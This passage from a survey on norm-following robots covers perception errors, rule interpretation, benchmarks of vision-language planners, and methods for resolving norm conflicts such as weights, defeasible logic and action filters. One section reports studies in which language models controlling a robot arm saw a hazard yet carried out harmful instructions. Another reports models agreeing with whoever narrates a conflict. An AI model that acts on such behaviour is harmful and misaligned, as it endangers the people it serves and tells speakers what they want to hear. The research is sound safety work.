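Many of the remaining violations came from what Waldner and colleagues call the grounding gap, the difference between the world and the facts given to the rules. The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average, while a cube in the middle of its cell has only about 2 centimetres to spare on each side. The error was at least 6.7 centimetres, or half a cell, in one push in ten, and at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell, in one in a hundred. When the simulator supplied the true positions, an arm with the same rules and planner obeyed the law in 93%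 of runs, 28.3 percentage points more than with the predicted positions.

False facts also triggered duties that did not apply. The rules required the arm to move the cube out of the centre 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. A care robot with the same problem might close the curtains on a fully dressed resident after wrongly inferring that it had exposed her. Counting violations would not reveal this mistake, since closing the curtains breaks no privacy rule.

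A safety margin removed much of the problem. When the planner treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on every side, the arm obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs and also reached its destination more often. The margin could hardly be wider, because the cube has only 4.3 centimetres of room in its cell. With a margin larger than that, it could not pass the centre without hanging over the edge of the grid. The margin is also too small to cover the rare errors of 19 centimetres.

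### What counts as being in the cell

Waldner and colleagues describe a second gap, between a legal verdict and a physical constraint. The law forbids the cube to be in the centre cell. But a cube could count as being in the cell when its midpoint is there, or when any part of it is. It could also matter only where the cube comes to rest, or everywhere it passes on the way. All four combinations are reasonable readings of the law, so the researchers scored the same runs under each:

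| What the arm does about illegal pushes | Midpoint, whole path | Any part, whole path | Midpoint, at rest | Any part, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 13.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Treats a violation as a cost | 55.7% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% |
| Drops illegal pushes | 94.8% | 65.5% | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The arm that drops illegal pushes obeyed the law in 65.5% or 97.8% of runs, depending only on how "in the cell" is defined. The lower figure differs slightly from 64.7% because it covers only this rule. The definition also changes the apparent benefit of the rules. The law-abiding arm does 2.8 times as well as the unconstrained one under the most lenient definition and 6.9 times as well under another. In about 18% of runs, the cube entered the forbidden cell only while moving between the planner's observations.

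The scores vary between interpretations even when the cube's exact position is known, so better cameras would not remove the variation. Waldner and colleagues did not repeat the runs with a planner built for each interpretation, so the table does not show how the arm would have behaved under a different one.

The curtain rule has the same problem. "Keep the curtains closed" could allow a gap of two centimetres or none, and it is unclear whether the robot would break the rule by briefly brushing the curtains aside as it passes with a trolley. Waldner and colleagues recommend that drafters state the physical interpretation they had in mind for each rule. But they discovered how many interpretations there were only when they built the system, and the carers and lawyers who write the rules would rarely see that stage.

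### Many readings at once

The curtain rule depends on two facts, but a household task may depend on many more. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a vision-language model in a robot. In one, the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and a logic-based planner uses the answers to plan. In the other, the model plans directly from the picture. The tasks involve no social norms, but whether a norm applies depends on the same kind of facts.

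Which method did better depended on how accurately the model read the scene. When the task was to stack easily seen coloured blocks, the logic-based planner solved 46% of problems and the learned planner 9%. In a simulated home, the logic-based planner solved 5% and the learned planner 34%. A single household task could require up to 120 readings. Even if each were right 99% of the time, all 120 would be right in only about 30% of attempts. The strongest models were right less than 90% of the time about whether things were open, within reach or next to each other. Not every error caused failure, but a single error could. If the model wrongly classified an action as impossible, the planner could reach a dead end, and if it wrongly classified an action as possible, the robot might keep attempting it.

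In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) reduce this problem by tracking the model's uncertainty. For each fact, their system records the probabilities that the model assigns to "true", "false" and "impossible to tell". It then lists the most likely states of the home until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. For example, if a bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first.

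On a version of the household tasks that gave the robot no hints about hidden objects, this method succeeded in 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. A planner that treated every reading as certain succeeded in 40%, 21.4% and 0%. The sets of tasks were small, apparently between 9 and 15 each, but the difference is large in all three.

Applied to norms, the method would provide a kind of safety margin for facts that are either true or false. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the resident is dressed and 95% sure that she is calm. If the two are independent, the probability that she is both is 90.25%. With a threshold of 90%, the robot considers no other possibility and opens the curtains. With a threshold of 99%, it must also allow for her being undressed and calm, so it needs a plan that is acceptable either way, such as offering her a dressing gown first.

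The system's weak point is that it treats repeated looks as separate pieces of evidence. Starting from even odds, two looks that each give a probability of 95% would together give 99.7%, even if the robot mistook the same towel for a dress both times. If it also misread her mood twice in this way, the probability of "dressed and calm" would rise above 99% and the robot would open the curtains. Azran and colleagues prove that repeated observation eventually leads to a plan that works, but the proof assumes that the model's estimate favours the truth whenever a fact is visible.

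The learned planners in *ViPlan* did not need the long list of readings, but at least one of them made little use of images. When Merler and colleagues replaced the picture of the home with a blank image, InternVL3.5 38B still solved 24% of the household tasks, the same share as before. It was apparently relying on the written information and on what usually happens in homes. That is often enough for putting away a book, but the robot could not learn from it that a resident is undressed this morning.

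### Seeing without noticing

*NormAct* measures how often planners notice a norm that nobody mentions. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In one task, the planner has to reach a rubbish bin on the other side of a road. It can walk straight across or use a marked crossing that is in view. Both routes reach the bin, but only the marked crossing respects the norm.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they gave the planners only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. In nearly half of all trials, they reached the goal and broke the norm. The researchers then repeated the scenes with a reminder of the general category, such as "Please follow traffic rules", or with the specific rule, such as using the crossing:

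| What the planner was told | Norm kept | Norm kept and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The goal and a category of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The goal and the specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Since the scenes and available actions stayed the same, the planners could often have followed the norm without a reminder. The effect of reminders varied by task. Planners gave way to another person in 38% of trials without a reminder and 90% with the general one. They stayed out of a private bedroom in 0.7%, 16.7% and 71.3% of trials as the reminder became more specific. Reminders made almost no difference on the road, where planners used the crossing in 37.3% of trials without one and 38.7% with the specific rule.

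Some of the low scores reflect how the benchmark defines a norm. A planner told to mop the floor fails if it doesn't put the mop back afterwards, and no planner did so without a reminder. A person might put it back later. In the bedroom task, a friend asks the robot to help find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. Some people would take the friend's request as permission to go in. *NormAct* does not compare the planners with people, so the 24.7% does not show how far they fall short of ordinary human behaviour. The improvement when planners receive the rule is firmer evidence, because it compares each planner's results with and without the rule.

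One explanation for the low scores would be that the planners don't know enough norms. The researchers tested this by giving Gemini 3 Pro extra information in different forms:

| Extra information for Gemini 3 Pro | Norm kept |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Five norms retrieved from a large collection | 24.5% |
| A short description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% |

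The retrieved norms came from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 entries about behaviour in particular settings. They hardly helped, while the scene descriptions helped almost as much as the rule itself. Gemini evidently knew most of these norms already, but did not connect them with the details in the picture that made them apply. This was the harder part, and the retrieved norms did not help with it. The description for the hand-washing task, by contrast, mentions a visible tap with the water running, and from that the planner could work out that it should turn the tap off. Nobody checked whether the search had returned relevant norms, so they may also have been the wrong ones.

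However, people wrote these descriptions and chose the few facts that mattered. Some descriptions also included guidance. The one for the bedroom task nearly stated the norm by telling the planner to consider whether it should enter even though the door was open. When Abrams and colleagues gave language models a formal list of all the facts about a scene in SNIC, the models did no better on average. Together, the two results suggest that planners benefit more from someone picking out the right facts than from having more facts.

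A second model can help pick the norm that applies. The researchers trained a small vision-language model, NormPredictor, on 1,100 generated pictures to describe what matters in a scene and suggest a norm. With its suggestions, Gemini followed the norm in 50.2% of scenes. NormPredictor named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes overall, but in only 34% of those with a queue. When NormPredictor received the goal without the picture, the share of scenes in which Gemini both followed the norm and reached the goal fell from 46% to 15.8%, so NormPredictor's suggestions did depend on the picture.

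### False facts and unused ones

Newer models still have this problem. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models, including the current flagships, control a simulated robot arm. Each model receives an ordinary instruction in a scene where carrying it out would endanger someone or damage something, such as closing a microwave when a cat is in the way of the door. The only safe choice is to decline. The researchers separately asked the same models whether the instruction was risky.

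| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Declined when controlling the arm | Caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

The first column probably overstates how well the models recognize risk. The researchers asked only about hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The question also directs attention to danger, which the instruction to the arm does not. This matters because a robot at work has to notice risks without being asked about them.

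Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 cases of harm by what the models wrote about them:

- In 48.7%, the model never mentioned the danger or whoever was at risk.
- In 26.2%, it mentioned them correctly but showed no sign of seeing a danger, for instance by treating a baby as a landmark for where to put something.
- In 16.3%, it recognised a danger and went ahead anyway.
- In 8.7%, it misread the scene, for instance by describing a lit stove as off.

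These figures depend on short comments that the models wrote after choosing their actions. The comments may omit dangers that a model detected or mention ones that didn't affect its choice. Still, some evidence from inside a network supports the same conclusion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found that a simple decoder could detect a hazard in a driving model's internal representation even though the planned path ran into the obstacle.

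The mix of causes also differs between models. Claude Fable 5.2 caused less harm than most, and in 67.6% of the cases where it did cause harm, it had identified a danger. In one case, it put medicine beside a baby, taking care to avoid a collision but overlooking the risk of poisoning. For GPT-6 Luna, the most common cause was never mentioning the danger.

Better perception, for example from a better camera, would therefore help a robot that applies explicit rules much more than one that relies on a learned model. In the experiment by Waldner and colleagues, supplying true facts removed about four-fifths of the law-abiding arm's violations. Among the models tested by Chang and colleagues, misreading the scene accounted for fewer than one harm in eleven. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

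False facts are also easier to plan for than oversights. An engineer who knows the sensors' error rates can work out the 9.75% before the robot enters the building and decide whether to add a margin or a second camera. There is no similar calculation for the chance that a learned planner will overlook that a resident is undressed. A supervisor can also find a false fact by comparing the derivation record with the room, but when a planner has ignored something, there may be no statement about it to check.

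A logic-based system can also miss things if a learned model selects its inputs. In *NSDL* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trained model listed the goals that still needed work in a picture of a room, and a conventional program turned the list into a schedule for several robots. The program almost eliminated ordering mistakes. But the model made 230 errors about goals that needed action, and 91% of these were failures to list the goal at all. Supplying the true positions of objects did not reduce these omissions. The program could not correct them because it never received the missing goals.

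Reminders help learned planners somewhat. When Chang and colleagues told the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings, the share of harmful episodes fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Asking the models to write down their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. A more specific reminder is a fixed question that the robot must answer before it touches the curtains, such as "Is anyone in this room undressed?" This ensures that the robot considers the question, but each answer is another judgment about the scene that may be wrong.

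## Deciding when norms conflict

Even a robot that has its facts right and has noticed every relevant norm may be unable to obey them all. Suppose the undressed resident who wants her curtains open has been depressed, and her care plan calls for daylight every morning. Opening the curtains would satisfy her request and the care plan but violate the privacy norm. A dressing gown would solve the problem, but hers is in the wash. The robot has to break at least one norm, so it needs a way to choose which.

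### Priorities and weights

A designer can rank the norms and have the robot protect the highest-ranked one. Alternatively, the designer can give each norm a weight, and the robot chooses the action that breaks norms with the lowest total weight. Suppose privacy has a weight of 5, while following requests and providing daylight have a weight of 3 each:

| Action | Norms broken | Total weight | Highest-ranked norm broken |
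|---|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains | Privacy | 5 | Privacy |
| Keep them closed | Requests, daylight | 3 + 3 = 6 | Requests or daylight |

If the robot sums weights, it opens the curtains, because privacy has a weight of 5 and the norms in favour of opening them total 6. If it follows a strict priority order, it keeps them closed, however many lower-ranked norms favour opening them. Raising the weight of privacy to 7 would also keep them closed, but not if another norm of weight 3 favoured opening them. Weights reproduce a strict order only if each norm outweighs all the lower ones combined.

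The strict order is easier to predict because a nurse only needs to know the ranking, but it works badly when outcomes are uncertain. If privacy always comes first, the robot keeps the curtains closed whenever there is the slightest chance of someone seeing in, and the lower norms hardly ever count. With weights, the robot can multiply the seriousness of a violation by its probability.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, suggest using both: the ranking decides first, and weights settle conflicts between norms of equal rank. The system they built uses weights alone. It expresses norms in temporal logic and lets the robot suspend any norm for a time step at a cost equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total:

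cost = Σ 0.99ᵗ × (combined weight of the norms suspended at step *t*)

The factor 0.99 makes each step count slightly less than the one before. The system was tested on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and do not let people be injured (40,000).

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, and vacuuming costs at least 200, so the robot waits. In another, the robot finds broken glass, and a person in the next room has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step costs 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up even though doing so damages the robot.

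In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and has an 80% chance of still talking when it arrives. If it warns them and then leaves the glass there forever, the cost is:

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

That decision depends on the discount factor of 0.99, which keeps the total penalty for an endless violation finite. With a factor of 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum it up instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. Staff who reviewed the four weights would probably never think to ask about the discount factor.

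The weights also have consequences that a designer may not intend. A single step of damage to the robot has a weight of 200 and injuring someone has a weight of 40,000, so the robot would accept a risk of just under 1 in 200 of injuring someone to avoid one step of damage to itself. An engineer can at least work this out from the weights and change them.

The assumption that a violation gets worse in proportion to how long it lasts is harder to fix. Much of the harm in exposing a resident to the street, for example, happens in the first few seconds. The method is also slow because the robot chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm at every step, which gives 16 combinations for four norms and more than a million for twenty.

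### Where the weights come from

In that system, the designer sets the weights. A group of carers might agree that privacy matters more than prompt service but not know whether it matters one and a half times as much or ten times as much. That ratio determines what the robot does when several norms together weigh against privacy.

A robot can instead infer the weights from what people do when norms conflict. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives the robot a list of norms and recordings of a demonstrator. The program starts with a guess at the weights and computes how a robot with those weights would act. It then adjusts the weights to bring that behaviour closer to the demonstrator's, and repeats both steps until the weights settle.

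They tested it on a grid of nine squares. The demonstrator starts in the bottom-left corner and follows two norms: always be in the good square, at the top left, and never be in the bad square, which lies between the start and the good square. Its route depends on the ratio of the two norms' weights.

| True weights (good, bad) | Demonstrator's route | Inferred weights (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|
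| 0.50, 0.50 | Straight through the bad square | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Through the centre | 0.32, 0.67 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Round the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.90 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Gives up on the good square | 0.00, 0.93 |

In the first row, the two norms have equal weight, but the program inferred that one has twice the weight of the other. It could not distinguish these cases because the demonstrator goes straight through whenever the bad square's weight is less than about 1.82 times the good square's. A robot with the inferred weights would copy the demonstrator perfectly on this grid but might act differently in another building. In the last row, the program also gave some weight to a norm against entering the good square, which the demonstrator did not have, and the robot then acted wrongly in some squares.

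The demonstrator also has to face real conflicts between norms. If the carers always find a dressing gown, a robot watching them learns nothing about how they would rank privacy against daylight. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a robot could make up dilemmas and ask people about them. The method is slow because the planner it builds on is slow, and Scheutz and Little later described this line of work as feasible only in small domains.

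### When people change their minds

Many conflicts in a nursing home arise because one person says different things at different times, and weights do little to resolve them. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives the example of a sister who said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables."

Their system works out what each statement implies for related actions. A prohibition extends to more specific actions, so "do not cook vegetables" also rules out cooking peppers. An obligation extends to more general ones, so a duty to wear a helmet is also a duty to wear head protection. These inferences are defeasible, meaning that a later statement that contradicts them can defeat them.

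The order of the statements therefore matters. If someone says "You cannot cook vegetables" and then "You must help cook vegetables", the second statement creates an exception. Helping is now a duty, but cooking vegetables alone is still banned. If the same person says them in the opposite order, the ban cancels the duty to help. Nobody has to rewrite the earlier norm, so exceptions are easy to add.

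Designers of such systems often add the principle that a more specific norm overrides a more general one. Olson and colleagues call this a red herring. For example, "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning" holds whether it comes before or after "You must cook on Monday", but the two don't conflict, because the cook can obey both by making something else. In their proofs, the later statement takes precedence in every real conflict, and the more specific norm holds regardless of order only where there is no conflict.

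Letting the latest statement override earlier ones can go wrong, though. Suppose a resident says on Monday "Wake me if my daughter rings" and on Tuesday "Don't wake me this afternoon." If the daughter rings that afternoon, the robot lets the resident sleep, although many people would assume that the daughter was still an exception. The calculus also covers only one speaker at a time, so the designer must still rank the authority of a resident's wishes against that of the home's rules.

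Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, corrected the conditions under which one statement defeats another. He also pointed out that the robot may have to check an infinite set of possible exceptions before accepting an inference, so any working version has to simplify. The robot also needs enough background knowledge to recognise a conflict. For example, a robot that is not supposed to cook vegetables will still cook peppers if it doesn't know that they are vegetables.

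### How consistently language models choose

A learned model has no list of norm weights to look up. Its trade-off between privacy and daylight is implicit, and its decisions may not follow any stable ranking of norms.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for a ranking of moral values in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok pairs of wrongs, such as a physical harm and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking can describe its choices, so an operator could not write a priority list for it even after watching everything it did.

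Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity in two orders of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 90% for each of those answers, and six of them were from GPT-5.2. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's comparisons, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least serious.

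These problems disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's answers. Four of the five models seemed to share almost the same sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Even if a supplier truthfully reported that a model ranks physical harm first on average, a nursing home would still not know what the model would do on a given day.

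Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and read their preferences from the first word or word fragment of the answer, so a model that reasons before it acts may do better. Results were more encouraging in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared verdicts on two wordings of the same dilemma. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs, with or without reasoning, though ten pairs are too few for precise rates. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), however, models weighed truthfulness against consequences differently when the prompt changed, even though the lie and its effects did not.

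Training or prompting can make models more consistent, but that alone doesn't improve their judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the options flipped a model's verdict in 14.3% of difficult moral choices. Training the model to argue about moral questions cut this to 6.6%, and putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt instead cut it to 2.1%. But in a separate test that presented conflicts from both sides, the trained model agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, about as often as before training. A robot with this weakness might agree with a resident that her curtains should be open and then agree with her daughter that they should be closed.

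### "Must" and "may"

A model has to understand what two norms require before it can weigh them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested simple inferences about obligation and permission in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and two Llama 3 models. In standard deontic logic, if you must do something, then you may do it. GPT-4o applied this rule inconsistently. It accepted the inference in only 57% of cases, but always accepted the logically equivalent one, that if you may not do something, you don't have to do it.

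Some of these errors are defensible. One question asked whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health." GPT-4o answered no because "can choose to" suggests that doing so is optional, and many people would agree. Its other errors are more worrying for a robot that has to follow local rules. Across all inferences about obligation and permission, it was right 94% of the time when the statements agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it. A model may therefore reason less reliably about house rules that contradict common sense, as some do.

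Newer reasoning models can apply a single clear rule almost perfectly. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested models on rules such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." The model is given four cards, each with half of the information about a case, and must pick the ones that could reveal a violation, which in this example are "blood" and "no gloves". The reasoning models gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B solved between 97.5% and 100% of these problems. Models without built-in reasoning, such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, solved between 17.5% and 77.5%. None of the problems involved a conflict between rules. Long legal rules also remain much harder for models, as Dou, Brena and colleagues found in *DeonticBench* (2026).

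Language models can also misclassify statements as obligations. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to" to everyday statements that impose no duty. The share that GPT-4o classified as expressing an obligation rose from 2% to 98%. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 models showed the same tendency. People showed it too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating of such statements rose from 1.90 to 3.33 with the added words, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. A care robot that relies on such a model could mistake a visitor's "You must try the cake" for a duty.

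The size of the effect depends on the question. Park and colleagues mostly asked whether a sentence was "deontic", and a linguist might well say that any sentence containing "must" is deontic. When they asked whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o almost always said no. They also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone could not fulfil an obligation, and the added words made no consistent difference there. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason lowered the average rate of false obligations from 88% to 28%. So the bias seems to affect how models label sentences more than how they handle conflicts, although nobody has tested this on a working robot.

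*The Deontic Gap* (2026), however, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used words such as "must" and "have to" less often in its stories than human writers did, at 9.7 times per 10,000 words compared with 25.7. Staff who ask a model to summarise the house rules should therefore check that the summary has not turned a duty into a suggestion.

### The letter and the spirit

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that a norm has a spirit, which its wording can miss. The rule that curtains must stay closed while a resident is undressed exists to keep her from being seen. A robot could obey the rule and still leave her door open to a corridor full of visitors. It could also keep the curtains closed during a fire, when a firefighter on a ladder needs to see whether anyone is in the room.

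A logic-based system cannot guard against either mistake unless someone has written a rule for it. Weights do not encode the purpose of a norm. With the firefighter at the window, opening the curtains still incurs the full privacy penalty of 5, although privacy hardly matters at that moment. The open door incurs no penalty, because no norm mentions doors.

A language model may well infer the purpose of the curtain rule, and it might close the door without being told. But a model free to depart from a rule's wording can also do so for a bad reason. If a resident's nephew argues persuasively that the rule was never meant for family, a model that tends to favor the speaker's account may accept this. Staff can tell the model to follow the spirit of the rules, but they can't check in advance how it will interpret that.

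Defenders of explicit rules can reply that experts should add exceptions as they discover them. With the procedure of Townsend and colleagues, experts do this before the robot is deployed. With the calculus of Olson and colleagues, they can add an exception afterwards with a single sentence. People can inspect each exception, and it applies every time. But they may not discover that an exception is missing until the robot needs it in an emergency, such as a fire.

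Another reply is to attach to each rule the value it serves. The SLEEC procedure already derives its rules from such values. If the robot kept that link, it could check whether closing the curtains would protect anyone's privacy in the present case. Since a mistake could expose the resident, a cautious designer might let the value make a rule stricter but never relax it. The robot would then close the door as well as the curtains, but it would still keep the curtains shut in front of the firefighter.

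## Combining a learned planner with explicit rules

Since staff cannot check in advance how a language model will interpret a rule, many engineers use a learned model for planning and explicit norms to limit what it may do. They can put the norms in the network's weights, in its training, between the planner and the motors, in formulas written for each scene, or in a separate module that gives the planner information about what is permissible. This choice largely determines what anyone can prove about the robot.

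### Rules built into a network

Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2012), in *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems*, built the rules of RoboCup, a football competition for robots, into a neural network and then trained it to learn more. They wrote each norm in input/output logic, as a pair of a condition and an obligation. In ordinary logic every statement implies itself, so if a system's conclusions stand for duties, the fact that a resident is undressed would imply a duty for her to be undressed. Input/output logic drops this principle and keeps facts separate from duties. This suits a neural network, which also has separate inputs and outputs.

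The translation creates one input unit for each fact, one hidden unit for each rule and one output unit for each obligation. A rule's hidden unit has positive connections from the rule's conditions and negative ones from its exceptions. Take the rule that the curtains must stay closed if the user asks for them to be opened and is undressed, unless the user is distressed. With simplified numbers, the connections from "asks" and "undressed" might each have a weight of 1 and the one from "distressed" a weight of −1. The hidden unit might switch on when its total input exceeds 1.5:

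- Asks, undressed, calm: 1 + 1 = 2, so the unit switches on and the network outputs the duty to keep the curtains closed.
- Asks, undressed, distressed: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the unit stays off.

Priorities work the same way. If one norm overrides another, the translation adds the stronger norm's extra conditions to the weaker one as exceptions. Permissions have no units of their own and serve only as exceptions to prohibitions.

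Boella and colleagues proved that a network built like this outputs exactly the obligations that follow from the rules, but only before training. Training adjusts the weights to fit the examples, and nothing in the method keeps a rule's weights from changing. If the weight from "undressed" fell to 0.4, the total for a calm, undressed user would be 1.4, so the unit would never switch on and the rule would be lost. The researchers reduced this risk by including examples of situations that the old rules cover, but this doesn't guarantee that the network keeps those rules.

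When Boella and colleagues built 20 of 29 rules into a network and trained it on examples of the other nine, it got every duty right in only 5.4% of test situations. A network that started without any rules scored 5.1%. With more rules built in, accuracy rose to as much as 91.2%, so the design worked well only when there was little left to learn. The researchers did not report how many of the built-in rules survived training. They also had not yet written a program to turn a trained network back into rules, so nobody could read which rules it followed after training.

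They also tested whether the network could learn how contrary-to-duty obligations relate to the norms they back up. In one example, a robot must not collide with an opponent, but if a collision is unavoidable, it must minimise the impact. Without a priority between these norms, the network produced both duties at once. After training on examples, it produced only the second duty in 95% of the test situations, and it reached 93% and 87% on two similar pairs. Dropping the original duty when the robot cannot fulfil it avoids contradictory instructions, but the output then no longer shows that the collision breaks a rule. Hatschka and colleagues warn against treating contrary-to-duty obligations as exceptions in this way.

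### Penalties during training

Rules can also influence a network from outside, by determining when it receives a penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) gave a theorem prover the norms and the facts of the situation at each training step. If the prover could prove that the agent's chosen action was forbidden, the agent received a penalty.

A prover is useful here because norms interact. For example, a traffic code may forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but permit them to turn right if it is safe. The permission is an exception to the ban only because turning right counts as proceeding. The code must also define "safe", perhaps by counting movement within a metre of another object as unsafe. Definitions like these, which specify what counts as what, are called constitutive norms. A designer who assigned penalties by hand would have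 to work out how all the norms combine.

The agent learns two scores for every action, one for its task and one for penalties. As with conflicting norms, it can either add the two or put penalties first and use the task score only to break ties. Neufeld tried both methods on a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts wander. A "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, which in practice ruled out eating ghosts. Both methods produced the same behaviour, and the size of the penalty made no difference.

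That is encouraging, since designers have no obvious way to choose the size of a penalty. But even an agent that puts penalties first relies on estimates from its training. The estimate may be wrong for a situation that rarely came up, and nothing else prevents the forbidden action. Penalties rule out violations only if the agent's estimates are right in every situation it will meet. Engineers might come close to this in a small maze, but not in a nursing home. They also have to retrain the agent whenever a norm changes.

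In return, the finished robot needs no theorem prover while it works. Later versions handle more complicated norms. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) added a technique for counting violations. In a series of case studies, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) used penalties to teach agents exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations about time.

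### Filtering the planner's actions

An action filter leaves the trained network as it is and checks its options while it works. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced one in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). At every step, it does the following:

1. It receives the facts that the agent has detected and a list of the actions available.
2. It translates them into logic and adds the norms, including constitutive norms that connect the prohibitions to particular actions.
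3. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
4. The filter removes the forbidden actions, and the learned policy chooses the most promising of the rest.
5. If no action is left, the filter considers each one in turn, subtracts the number of norms it would violate from the number it would comply with, and passes on the actions with the highest score.

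The norm in their version of Pac-Man was "do not eat ghosts", but the player's only actions are to stop or to move north, south, east or west. Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two squares to the north, at (2, 5). If they move towards each other, they will meet at (2, 4). The filter cautiously assumes that the ghost will go wherever it would cause a violation, so it counts moving north as eating the ghost and removes that action.

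In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), the same researchers tested the filter over 1,000 games for each set of norms. The player had learned to eat scared ghosts, which are worth 200 points each.

| Norms in the filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
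| Do not eat ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Do not eat ghosts or go near power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The filter eliminated nearly all violations without making the player lose more games. The prover usually took about a thousandth of a second. Because the norms are separate from the network, the researchers could switch to a "vegetarian" version, which protects only the blue ghost, without retraining the player. The prover can be replaced too, as Hatschka and colleagues showed by rebuilding the filter with an answer set solver.

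Neufeld and colleagues proved that the actions left after step 4 never violate a norm, provided that the facts and norms are correct. A filter cannot correct false facts, and because of them the robot arm of Waldner and colleagues broke the law in about a third of its runs. In Pac-Man the facts come straight from the game, but they can still change after the filter has checked them. In one of 100 preliminary games of the vegetarian version, Pac-Man entered a square with a power pellet at the same moment as the blue ghost. The ghost was not yet scared when the filter approved the move, but it became scared during the move and Pac-Man ate it. A care robot would have the same problem if a resident took off her dressing gown while it was opening the curtains.

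Step 5 has its own weakness, because it counts violations without considering how serious they are. For the resident whose dressing gown is in the wash, opening the curtains breaks one norm and keeping them closed breaks two. A filter that counts violations would have the robot open them, unless the designer had ranked privacy above the other norms. The count also depends on how the designer divides norms into rules. For example, "Do not eat ghosts" is two rules in the program, one for each ghost.

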